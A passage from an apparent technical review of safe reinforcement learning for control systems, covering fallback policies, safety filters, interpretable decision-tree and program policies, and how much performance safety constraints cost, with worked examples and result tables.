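| Tests | Simulated robots, control from images and a real model race car | Simulated cart and pole, and a simulated walker |
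| Violations during training | Measured average cost within the budget in all tests | At most one failure per training run on the cart and pole |

### A cautious policy to fall back on

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, can use a cautious starting policy trained in an imperfect simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost of the run so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the learner takes this action and the cautious policy then takes over. If the total is below the budget, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes control.

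Suppose the budget is 10 and there is no discount. If a run has used 4 so far and the estimate is 5, the learner may act. If the run has used 6 and the estimate is still 5, the cautious policy takes over.

The learner trains mainly in a learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without consequences. A simulated run ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there, so it has an incentive to avoid a takeover whenever it can do better alone. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect useful data.

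Wendl and colleagues proved that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with high probability, and that the policy's average performance approaches the optimum. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian.
- The dynamics, reward and cost have known Lipschitz constants.
- The dynamics satisfy a known smoothness bound, like B above.
- The cautious policy stays within the budget under every plausible model, and from any state its expected cost is no higher than the optimal policy's.

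The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the cost of each step. In the proof, the weight of this penalty is

C γ (1 + √n) β / [ (1 − γ) s ]

where n is the number of state variables, s is the noise level and C bounds the cost per step and the size of the kernel. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and s = 0.1, the weight is 5,940. A model uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add about 6 to the estimated cost of each step, although the real cost cannot exceed 1. With this weight, the cautious policy would stay in control until the model was extremely accurate.

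The experiments used an ensemble of neural networks to measure uncertainty, so they test the algorithm more than the theorem. In five simulated tasks, the real dynamics differed from those used to train the starting policy. SOOPER was the only one of four methods to stay within the limit in all five. Wherever another method also met the limit, SOOPER performed at least as well. It also learned to swing up a pole from camera images.

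The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the starting policy and met the safety constraint throughout training. This is encouraging because delays and noise complicate control on a real machine. But the theorem limits only the expected cost. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on individual states and learning without resets between runs to future work.

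### Staying where the model is reliable

Dyna-SAuR, a method by Eisele and colleagues, doesn't require a safe starting policy. It trains an ensemble of networks on the recorded data to predict what happens next, and treats a state and input as reliable if the predictions largely agree. It then trains a safety filter inside this model to avoid both failures and unreliable predictions. With the filter in place, a second learner practises the task in the model and on the machine. The new data extend the reliable region, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

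For each state, the filter draws a boundary between allowed and forbidden inputs. With a single input between −1 and 1, the filter sets this boundary with one number, v. The sign of v determines which side is allowed, and its size determines how strict the filter is. If v = 0.25, the filter allows inputs above −0.5; if v = 0.75, only those above 0.5; and if v = −0.75, only those below −0.5. An earlier design required the learner to set more numbers and could describe the same boundary in many ways. When Eisele and colleagues switched back to it, the method could no longer learn a reliable filter that also allowed good performance.

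The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in the safe and reliable region and a large penalty for leaving it. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. If a state's value is 99, a formula that Eisele and colleagues derived implies that the machine will last at least 527 steps on average. This bound holds only if the learned value is accurate and the model matches the machine.

Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other methods when tested on a cart and pole with four state variables and a walker with 17, using ten random seeds for each. One of the other methods was PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, another learned a filter by trial and error, and the third learned a model but had no safety mechanism. Among the three safety methods, Dyna-SAuR earned the most reward on the cart and pole and about as much as PPO with a multiplier on the walker. The method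 without a safety mechanism earned more on both tasks.

The reduction in failures is large enough to be convincing for these simulations, but the count began only after each method had received its initial data or practice. The recorded data can come from any controller, including one that fails, so a low count can leave out failures that occurred while the data was being collected. On the walker, the policy's performance also stopped improving after a strong start. Eisele and colleagues think the method has difficulty extending the reliable region when there are many state variables.

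## Can people read and check a learned controller?

Safety filters and stability proofs don't require anyone to understand how a policy chooses its inputs. An interpretable policy makes this possible because a person can follow its form, which may be a small decision tree, a short program or a formula with a few numbers. The scalar machine x′ = 1.2x + u, which has an input limit of 0.5 and breaks beyond |x| = 4, could use these rules:

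- If x is above 2.1, apply −0.5.
- If x is below −2.1, apply +0.5.
- Otherwise, apply no input.

This policy is easy to read, but it is unsafe. From x = 2, the state stays between 2 and 2.5 for 49 steps and then happens to be 2.099. Because this is just below the threshold, the policy applies no input, and the machine moves to 2.52, outside its safe set of |x| ≤ 2.5. From there, even full braking cannot keep it within its limit, which it exceeds at step 75, so a 70-step test would have missed the violation.

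A reader can find the fault with one multiplication. With no input, a state of 2.1 grows by a factor of 1.2 to 2.52, which is past the set's upper limit of 2.5. Lowering the threshold to 2.08 fixes this. The largest state at which the controller doesn't brake then grows to only 2.496, and full braking keeps every state between 2.08 and 2.5 inside the set.

### Readable policies and added explanations

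*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and distinguishes policies that are interpretable by design from explanations produced after training.

Some methods explain a trained neural network without replacing it as the controller. They may identify the measurements that most influenced an action, or summarise the policy through a few critical states. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the state that would have changed the action. For example, if a network had learned the rules above and braked at x = 2.2, a counterfactual explanation would be that it would not have braked at x = 2.1. Such explanations can help an engineer investigate an incident or notice that the network relies on an irrelevant sensor. But an explanation of a single decision doesn't rule out dangerous behaviour in other states.

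With an interpretable policy, an engineer can work out the action for any state, look for missing cases and change one rule without retraining the rest.

A decision tree that imitates a network can be used to explain the network or to replace it. Suppose the tree matches 99% of the network's decisions. If the network stays in control and makes 50 decisions a second, the tree misdescribes its behaviour about once every two seconds. If the tree replaces the network, its rules describe the controller exactly, but the decisions that differ from the network's may affect performance. Saulières counts 54 works that learn an interpretable policy directly and 34 that fit an interpretable substitute to an existing policy. Half of the substitutes are decision trees.

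### Distilling a network into a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the state, such as whether a pole leans more than 5° to the right. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which gives the action. Reinforcement learning has difficulty training trees directly, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a neural network first and then extract a tree from it. Their method, VIPER, has five steps:

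1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it chooses.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Let the tree control the machine, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, fit another tree and return to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in tests.

Step 3 is necessary because the tree's mistakes can lead to states that the network never visits. An earlier imitation method, DAGGER, already included this step. VIPER also gives each state a weight,

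V(x) − min Q(x, u)

which is the reward that the worst action would lose compared with the network's own action. If the two actions in one state are worth 100 and 99, the weight is 1. If the pole is about to fall and the actions are worth 100 and 0, the weight is 100, so the second state appears about 100 times as often in the data for the next tree. The tree can then save its limited number of tests for states where a mistake is expensive.

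VIPER's trees were much smaller than DAGGER's. To play the Atari game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together), while DAGGER needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues proved a performance bound for a related algorithm. The proof doesn't cover VIPER itself because it requires a convex loss, which trees don't have.

A tree of 769 nodes is still a lot to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person could trace a single decision through a deep VIPER tree but could not realistically carry out the policy by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

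### Searching for a short program

A decision tree with a fixed action at each leaf needs many leaves to approximate even a simple formula. Matching u = −0.79x to within 0.05 over the motor's range takes ten. A program avoids this because it can combine rules with formulas.

Verma, Murali and colleagues proposed programmatic reinforcement learning in 2018. The designer defines a small programming language for the task, and an algorithm guided by a trained neural network searches for a program in that language. Bastani and colleagues noted that neural networks outperformed such programs even at balancing a pole on a cart. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues add that somebody has to design each language carefully, which limits what the programs can express.

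Bosio and colleagues let a language model write ordinary Python instead. Language models are good at the structure of a program but poor at choosing precise numbers, so the method divides the work:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and two of the best programs so far, and writes new versions.
2. The method replaces every number in a new program with an adjustable parameter.
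3. A numerical search tries 100 sets of values in simulation and keeps the best.
4. The best programs go into a database, which supplies examples for the next round.

The table shows the rewards for five simulated tasks, where the maximum reward for each task is 1,000. Both versions had the same computing time, between 2 and 10 hours depending on the task.

| Task | Language model alone | With numerical search |
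|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | 533 | 591 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Run as a two-legged cheetah | 159 | 252 |
| Walk on four legs | 62 | 181 |
| Walk backwards as a Unitree A1 robot | 34 | 153 |

The best programs all have fewer than 35 lines. The pendulum program has two rules. When the pendulum is more than about 28° from upright, the program pushes as hard as it can in the direction of the swing. Closer to upright, it pushes back in proportion to the speed and the sine of the angle. An engineer would recognise the first rule as a way of adding energy and the second as a standard stabilising law.

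Other programs are easy to misread. The ball-in-cup program contains two conditions that are always true, because they only require an absolute value to exceed a negative number, but they seem to restrict when the program moves the cup. In the cheetah program, the variable "vel", for velocity, contains the fourth to sixth measurements, which are positions according to the program's own header. The program still earns its reward, but a reader who trusts the variable's name would misunderstand it.

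The comparison doesn't include neural policies, so it doesn't show how much worse the short programs perform than neural policies would. The cheetah averages 2.5 metres per second, a quarter of the speed needed for full reward.

*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) uses a similar two-level search to schedule factory jobs. One of its programs gives priority to the jobs with the most work remaining whenever a weighted sum of five measures, such as the share of machines available, is positive. A reader can calculate the sum but cannot easily tell from the weights which situations make it positive.

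### Learning the numbers in a known controller

A learner can also keep a structure that engineers already understand and adjust only its parameters. Bradtke's learner, described in the first section, kept the form u = −Kx and learned only K. An engineer can quickly check whether K lies in the range that keeps the machine stable.

A PID controller, which Stooke and colleagues used to adjust the Lagrange multiplier, has three such numbers: its gains on the current error (the desired value minus the measured one), the running sum of errors, and the latest change in the error.

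*Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) treats the controller's gains as the weights of a very small actor network and starts training from hand-picked values. The critic is a deep network, but it is used only during training.

Some methods preserve only part of the structure. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), a neural network adjusts the gains of a PID controller as operating conditions change. An engineer can read the gains at any moment, but not the rule that sets them. *Safe, visualizable reinforcement learning for process control with a warm-started actor network* (Bras, 2025) fits a network to a PI law, which is PID without the derivative term, before reinforcement learning begins. This policy has only two inputs, the error and its running sum, so an engineer can plot all of it as a surface, which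 starts flat and bends during training.

A network can also start as an exact copy of an MPC. With a linear model and linear limits, MPC's input is a piecewise linear function of the state. For the scalar machine, a one-step MPC that values the next state at 1.95x² gives u = −0.79x, capped at 0.5 in either direction. Two neurons reproduce this exactly:

u = 0.5 − max(0, 0.79x + 0.5) + max(0, 0.79x − 0.5)

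Braniff and Tian use YANNs to initialise the actor and critic in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025). In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks* (2026), they apply the approach to chemical processes, where they attribute the slow adoption of reinforcement learning largely to a lack of trust and long training times. The engineer knows exactly what the network does when training starts, but this knowledge becomes outdated as training changes the weights.

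In 2020, Gros and Zanon instead kept the MPC itself as the policy and used reinforcement learning to adjust the numbers in its cost and model. For the scalar machine, the learner could adjust the weight P on the next state, which gives a gain of 1.2P / (1 + P). Suppose the true factor is 1.3 but the MPC's model still uses 1.2. The best gain is then 0.89, and the learner can reach it by raising P to about 2.8. But P then no longer measures the cost of later states, which is about 2.15x². An engineer who read P as that cost would overestimate it, and the MPC would still predict the next state with the wrong factor.

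Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah (2026), in *Soft MPCritic*, list other difficulties with learning the parameters of an MPC. Its optimisation problem may stop having a solution during training, and solving and differentiating it at every learning step takes a lot of computation. Their planner avoids the derivatives by sampling many input sequences, simulating them with learned models, and averaging the sequences, giving more weight to those with lower cost. A learned Q-function estimates the cost beyond the end of the plan.

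On a simulated quadrotor, this method learned to complete laps between obstacles reliably. The same planner without the Q-function did not complete them reliably, even with exact dynamics. Engineers can inspect the predicted trajectories and their costs, but neural networks supply both the predictions and the Q-function. The limits are also only terms in the cost function, so the planner can exceed them to make more progress.

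### What readability costs

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted decision trees from ten trained networks and then made them smaller. In the table, the rows for Pong, the first cart and pole, and the first half-cheetah come from Bastani and colleagues. The other rows are four of Ringer and Tokic's results. Higher rewards are better.

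| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Cart and pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |
| Cart and pole | 500 | 488 | up to 2,047 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 | up to 2,047 |
| Walker | 3,917 | 1,815 | up to 2,047 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 | up to 2,047 |

Trees lost little reward on simple tasks. For walking and running, they either lost about half of the reward or grew to thousands of nodes, too many for people to read and check. The two half-cheetah results are not directly comparable, because the second network was much better and probably harder to imitate. The lunar lander tree outperformed its network, possibly because the network had overfitted.

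Ringer and Tokic's main pruning method counts how often the policy uses each node and removes the least-used ones, as long as the average reward stays above a threshold. On a version of the lunar lander with continuous inputs, the tree kept 90% of the network's reward with 1,024 leaves, 62% with 126 and 78% with 32. The rise from 62% to 78% may be chance, since rewards varied widely between runs.

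Removing rarely used nodes is risky for a safety-critical controller, since a branch that handles an emergency may hardly ever run. The reward check protects that branch only if the emergency occurs during testing and mishandling it noticeably lowers the average reward.

*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) limits this loss. The tool starts from a known finite-state model instead of a trained network. A program called a model checker calculates the best possible controller, and the tool discards states in which the choice of action hardly matters. It then fits a decision tree to the remaining states and prunes the tree. The model checker calculates the pruned tree's performance, and the tool accepts the tree only if that performance is within ε of the optimum.

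In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site while avoiding obstacles, and has a 10% chance of slipping at each move. An exact tree from the previous version of the tool has 33 nodes. The new version needs 21, or five if ε is 0.001. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, right to the next edge and then down. This route is slightly worse than the best one because the robot risks slipping into an obstacle on the way up.

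Kinská and colleagues consider a tree small enough to explain if it has at most 15 nodes. Across 38 benchmarks, the tool produced 15 such trees with no loss allowed, 28 with ε = 0.000001 and 30 with ε = 0.01. For tasks like the robot's, ε is a probability of failure, so 0.01 allows up to one extra failure in 100 runs. Most of the gain in readability came at the smaller value, which is encouraging for safety. However, most of the benchmarks model protocols and distributed algorithms, so the result may not hold for machines that move continuously.

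*Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) measures what engineers give up by keeping only the three gains of a PID controller. It compares the best PID from an extensive search with the same PID plus a neural network, on simulated systems from three families that were not used for training. When training started from the tuned PID, adding the network reduced the control cost by 3.5%, 3.5% and 1.9% in the three families. In the third, most of the improvement seems to have come from further tuning of the PID.

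When training started from generic gains, the combination missed its 5% improvement target in every family and did worse than the tuned PID in two. The comparison favours the tuned PID, because the search for its gains used at least 650 times the budget of one training run. It also shows that a good PID gave up little performance on these systems.

A neural network can perform worse than the control law it started from. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) used a control law to weaken the vortices behind an object in a simulated flow. The law reduced the objective by 3.83%, while a network that started from the law and stayed close to it during training reduced the objective by only 3.33%.

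### Do people understand these policies?

All these studies measure readability by size. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves may be a poor measure, because people may find a larger tree clearer if it tests familiar quantities. Kinská and colleagues note that the complexity of the tests matters as well as their number.

Ringer and Tokic write that studies with human subjects have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies, but one of the two works they cite is described in its title as a position paper. They call for user studies of their own trees. They do not report asking people to predict a policy's actions or find a fault in it, and neither do Bastani, Kinská, Bosio and their colleagues. So there is evidence that these policies are small, but not yet that engineers understand them. The misleading names in the cheetah program are a reason to test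 that understanding directly.

### Does a readable policy make a machine safer?

Bastani and colleagues ran the clearest test of the link between readability and safety, using a simplified version of Pong in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play. Both the neural network and a 31-node tree from VIPER achieved the maximum score in testing. They then described the game and the tree as logical formulas and used a solver to search for a way the tree could lose. The solver took under five seconds to find that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen.

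The original network didn't make this mistake, so converting it into a readable tree had introduced the fault. But the tree's simple form made the fault easy to find and repair. Bastani and colleagues added a rule at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in this situation, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. They had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

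In a second test, which concerned stability, a tree and a network both balanced a pole on a cart with a perfect score. Neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall too far, and being able to read the tree did not fix this. To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to extract a new one from a controller designed for stability. The new tree had three nodes, with a linear formula at each leaf. They used an approximation of the dynamics to prove it stable in a small region around the upright position.

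Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the original Atari Pong, so they could not check whether their 769-node tree would ever lose. They could check only how far the measurements could change before the tree chose a different action, which took under three seconds per state. A verifier for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on each of four states, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

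Trees are faster to check because each leaf covers one region of states and applies one action or formula there. A three-node tree has only two cases to check, far fewer than the on-off patterns of the neurons in a typical neural network. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of no way to verify a neural policy's stability except by checking a grid of states. The newer verifiers described in the previous section have narrowed the gap between trees and neural networks, at least for small systems.

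A network can also pass verification when no one can read it. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small neural networks. A model checker then looked up the network's action in every reachable state and calculated the probability of meeting the requirement. This works for any policy, provided the system model has a manageable number of states. In 18 runs across three such models, every network achieved the best possible probability.

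Gross also tested a safety requirement about fuel reserves. In one run, the language model edited a network to match a set of optimal actions more closely. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the network no longer met the requirement. After one round of feedback from the model checker, it did again. A network can therefore imitate good decisions closely and still fail a safety requirement, so the requirement needs its own check. The same is true of a tree that imitates a network.

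Readability is most useful for finding mistakes that a verifier cannot, because a verifier only checks the requirement it is given. In one of Kinská and colleagues' benchmarks, several computer processes compete for a shared resource, and the controller must ensure that one of them eventually reaches a certain stage. The previous version of the tool produced a tree with 171,373 nodes, which the new version reduced to a single node because almost none of the choices affect the outcome. Both trees would pass a model checker, but the small one gives the engineer a reason to ask whether the requirement was the intended one.

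## How much performance does safety cost?

Cost budgets, safety filters and readable forms all rule out some policies. The best policy that remains cannot earn more than the best policy overall:

max J(π) over the allowed policies ≤ max J(π) over all policies

The two sides are equal if the best policy overall is one of the allowed ones. Suppose the reward for the scalar machine, x′ = 1.2x + u with |u| ≤ 0.5, is −(x − 2.3)² at each step, so its best policy is to hold x at 2.3. This takes an input of −0.46, and 2.3 is inside the largest safe set, |x| ≤ 2.5, so the safety constraint does not reduce performance. If the designer also wants protection against disturbances of up to 0.1, the safe set shrinks to |x| ≤ 2. The controller then has to aim for 1.9 to leave room for a disturbance, which lowers the reward by 0.16 per step even when no disturbance occurs.

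This argument compares the best possible policies, which training rarely finds. In practice,

reward of the trained policy = reward of the best allowed policy − shortfall in training

A constraint can't raise the reward of the best allowed policy and may lower it, but it can also help the trained policy get closer to that best reward, for example by preventing thousands of training runs that would end in a crash. If the best reward falls from 100 to 95 while the trained policy's shortfall falls from 20 to 10, the trained policy's reward rises from 80 to 85.

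A constraint can also make training harder, so the multiplier methods' large loss of reward in the Safety Gym comparison may include both the loss that the limit makes unavoidable and further loss from poor training.

### Comfort limits in a heated house

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend et al., 2026) varies the type of constraint and the algorithm separately. It simulates a house in Brussels with a 15 kW heat pump and floor heating. Every 15 minutes, the controller decides how hard to run the heat pump, aiming to use as little electricity as possible while keeping the temperature in a comfort range around 22.5 °C. The range extends 0.5 to 3 degrees either way when the family is at home and 3 to 10 degrees at other times. This is mathematically the same problem as avoiding a crash, although a cold room is less serious.

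The soft formulation minimises energy plus a weight w times the temperature violation. With w = 1, being one degree outside the range is penalised as much as drawing 4 kW. The tests covered MPC and two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2.

The hard formulation allows no violation of the limits. MPC uses a weight of 1,000, which is large enough to act as a hard constraint whenever the limits can be met. The learners use a Lagrange multiplier with a budget of zero and a cap of 100. Both learners were also trained with a fixed weight of 100 to see whether the multiplier itself made a difference.

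The table gives averages over three 14-day test periods. Energy is in kWh per square metre, and one degree-hour of violation means one degree outside the range for one hour.

| Algorithm | Soft, w = 2 | Soft, w = 100 | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | energy 2.16, violation 6.5 | – | energy 2.30, violation 4.3 |
| SAC | energy 2.11, violation 13.1 | energy 3.10, violation 3.8 | energy 2.81, violation 7.5 |
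| DDPG | energy 2.13, violation 14.3 | energy 2.83, violation 5.2 | energy 2.76, violation 12.7 |

Compared with the soft formulation at w = 2, the hard formulation used 7% more energy with MPC, 33% more with SAC and 30% more with DDPG. Violations fell by 33%, 43% and 11%, respectively. The 11% reduction is much smaller than the variation between DDPG's random seeds, so it may be due to chance.

The last reductions in comfort violations took much more energy per degree-hour than the earlier ones. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one degree-hour of violation took roughly 0.1 to 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Moving from w = 2 to the hard formulation took about 13 kWh per degree-hour avoided with MPC, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG.

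The learners' figures depend on the multiplier's cap of 100. With a violation budget of zero, the multiplier could only rise. It reached the cap in all ten training runs because some violation was unavoidable: a run could start outside the comfort range, and the house had no cooling. At the cap, one degree outside the range is penalized as much as drawing 400 kW. A different cap would probably have changed the 30%. A positive budget would let the multiplier settle, but Liebeskind and colleagues point out that permitting some violation would be a different requirement.

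The unavoidable violations also help explain why every hard controller broke the limits. MPC also planned with a simplified model of the house, whose temperature predictions were typically off by about 0.25 degrees in validation. The learners' constraint applied only to the expected total violation, and their estimates of that total were still above zero when training ended.

At w = 2, the three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy, and Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the algorithm does. That conclusion is convincing for moderate weights, although even there the learners had about twice as much violation as MPC, but it is less convincing for strict limits. Under the hard formulation, SAC used 22% more energy than MPC and still had 73% more violation. A near-strict limit was therefore achievable with much less energy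 than the learners used, at least for a controller with MPC's information. MPC received exact forecasts of occupant heat and estimated the temperatures inside the walls and floor, while the learners had neither.

Whether safety reduces performance also depends on which controller is used for comparison. The conventional controller supplied with the simulation used 2.50 kWh per square metre and had 59 degree-hours of violation, about half of them in the two hours after the comfort range changed. It didn't use forecasts, so it couldn't heat the house in advance. Hard MPC used 8% less energy and cut violations by 93%. These results come from a single simulated building with perfect weather forecasts.

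### Filtering during training or only afterwards

A safety filter can also cost performance, particularly if the policy has never trained with it.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this effect on a simulated quadrotor. They trained PPO to fly a figure-eight that extends slightly beyond the position limits, so following it perfectly would break them. They then made three changes to the training:

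- A predictive safety filter corrected every unsafe action.
- The reward fell by α|u − û|² whenever the filter changed the proposed input û to u.
- Every run started in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

The table compares these policies with ordinary PPO, with and without a penalty for violations during training. The highest possible return is 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
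|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best violation penalty | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| With filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| With filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter after training lowered the policy's return by 10%, from 222 to 200. Training with the filter recovered more than half of that loss. The best filtered policy still scored 6.5% less than the best unfiltered one, which reached 229 but broke the limits. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the ideal path lies partly outside the limits.

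Training with the filter gave only a 2% advantage over a well-chosen violation penalty, which is small compared with the variation between runs. On a real quadrotor, with five flights per policy and a maximum return of 375, the average return was 264 for ordinary PPO with the filter added after training, 312 for PPO trained with a violation penalty, and 316 for PPO trained with the filter. Most of the gain in return therefore came from discouraging unsafe actions during training, which a simple penalty also did. The filter's clearer benefit was nearly eliminating violations during training in the first simulation.

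Training with the filter also took fewer steps. The fastest version without a filter needed 1.8 times as many to pass a return of 200. However, each step took about five times as long to compute with the filter. In a more detailed simulator, where the simulation took most of the time, the difference was only about 13%.

Schoellig and colleagues found a similar gain in learning speed in a smaller demonstration. A deep Q-network learned to swing up a pole on a cart while a barrier-function filter kept the cart between −1 and 2.4 on its track. The network reached high returns in fewer steps with the filter than without it. One likely reason is that a run ended whenever the cart left the track, so the filter gave the network longer runs to learn from.

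### A game between robots

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, using a simulated game in which two four-legged robots try to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safety filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with the filter on, and left it on for the matches.

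They compared the result with four other training methods. Each method's policies played without a filter and with the same filter added after training. The table also covers a second game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends. Each cell gives the percentage of games won, then the percentage of games without a safety violation.

| Training method | Symmetric game, no filter | Symmetric game, with filter | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, with filter |
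|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the run at a violation | 56 / 84 | 51 / 88 | 68 / 70 | 46 / 69 |
| Penalise violations | 53 / 76 | 54 / 89 | 51 / 69 | 42 / 77 |
| CPO | 38 / 65 | 41 / 84 | 22 / 47 | 31 / 71 |
| PPO with multiplier | 37 / 69 | 45 / 92 | 63 / 68 | 50 / 76 |
| Train with the filter | – | 77 / 90 | – | 78 / 88 |

Adding the filter after training made the policies safer in seven of the eight cases, but they still didn't play well. In the attack-and-defence game, adding it lowered the win rate of three of the four methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. Policies trained with the filter won far more games, with similar or better safety. This is strong evidence for training with the filter, because only the training differed. Even with the learned filter, about one game in ten included a violation.

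Wu and colleagues also tested a real robot against a human opponent, with ten trials in each role. The policy trained with the filter succeeded in seven trials as attacker and seven as defender, while the best alternative succeeded in five and six. Ten trials per role are too few to rank the policies reliably, and the alternatives played without the filter. As a defender, the CPO policy had no violations, but it avoided close contact and so never stopped the human from scoring.

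### Reasons to add or remove a filter later

Engineers may not know all the limits when they train a policy. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) presents a controller that enforces constraints on a learned policy in real time, including constraints specified after training. A filter added later may lower performance, but retraining the policy for every new limit could be impractical.

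In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) instead remove the filter after training. They argue that humanoid robots have too little computing power and too much sensor noise for a filter to work well during operation. In simulation, a barrier-function filter corrects the policy's actions, and an extra reward term encourages the policy to propose safe actions itself. The filter uses a simplified model of the robot, such as the position of its centre of mass, for which a formula gives the correction without a solver. The formula assumes continuous time, but the researchers prove for a simple model that the resulting error vanishes as the simulation's time step shrinks.

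The trained policy controlled a real Unitree G1 humanoid without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that made ordinary policies fail. So a policy can learn some of a filter's behaviour, but the proof covers only the filtered motion during training and doesn't extend to the network's actions afterwards. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter in the quadrotor simulations, every type of policy broke the limits, though larger penalties during training reduced the number of violations.

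### When a filter costs nothing

In theory, training with a safety filter need not reduce performance below that of the best safe policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a "perfect" filter, which always outputs an action that keeps the machine in its largest safe set and never changes an action that is already safe.

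The proof compares two Bellman equations. For the best safe policy, the equation is

V(x) = max over safe u of E[ r(x, u) + γV(x′) ]

For a learner with a filter φ, which turns a proposal û into φ(x, û), it is

V(x) = max over all û of E[ r(x, φ(x, û)) + γV(x′) ]

At x = 2, the scalar machine's safe inputs run from −0.5 to +0.1. A perfect filter passes all of these and replaces every higher proposal with one of them. Choosing the best proposal therefore gives the same result as choosing the best safe input. This is true in every state, so the two equations have the same solution. A policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided it runs with the same filter.

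The theorem requires that

- every run starts inside the largest safe set,
- the dynamics and the reward do not change over time,
- the rewards are bounded, and
- a perfect filter exists and does not change over time.

The learner must also converge in the filtered environment. Standard convergence proofs still apply there, but neural-network learners often don't meet the proofs' conditions. The theorem compares the trained policy with the best safe policy, so it is consistent with the argument that safety can lower the best achievable reward. It doesn't predict how long training will take.

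The main practical obstacle is obtaining a perfect filter, because engineers can compute the largest safe set only for small systems. In the earlier example, a filter that also guards against disturbances prevents the scalar machine from holding x at 2.3. If such disturbances never occur, that filter is too strict and the theorem no longer applies.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving quickly around a circle inside walls. One filter worked like model predictive shielding, with a stationary car as the safe end point. With this filter, SAC had no violations in any of the five training runs per task. Its final return matched unfiltered SAC's on the goal task and exceeded it on the circle task, where fast driving near walls makes unfiltered exploration especially wasteful.

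These results support the idea that a filter can reduce the training shortfall. But the backup policy first needed two million steps of training, while the driving policies were compared after only 100,000 to 150,000. Both the violation count and the apparent saving in experience cover only the driving policies' training.

Wu and colleagues extended the theorem to games between two players. If both players use perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. This guarantee doesn't cover an opponent that may break the safety rules. Wu and colleagues leave open the effect of imperfect filters.

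### Different proposals, same result

Learning can be slow even with a perfect filter. At x = 2, a filter that picks the nearest safe input replaces proposed inputs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 with 0.1. All three proposals earn the same reward, so a learner that tries small variations around 0.3 gets no indication of which way to move. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

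The effect of aliasing depends on whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy. The studies above treat it as part of the environment, so a critic has to learn from data that different proposals have the same result. Other methods make the filter the last layer of the policy and calculate gradients through it. For the scalar machine, that gradient is zero at a proposal of 0.3, because a small change in the proposal doesn't change the output. Markgraf and colleagues proved that both arrangements have the same optimal value under mild assumptions, but found in experiments that aliasing is more harmful when the filter is part of the policy.

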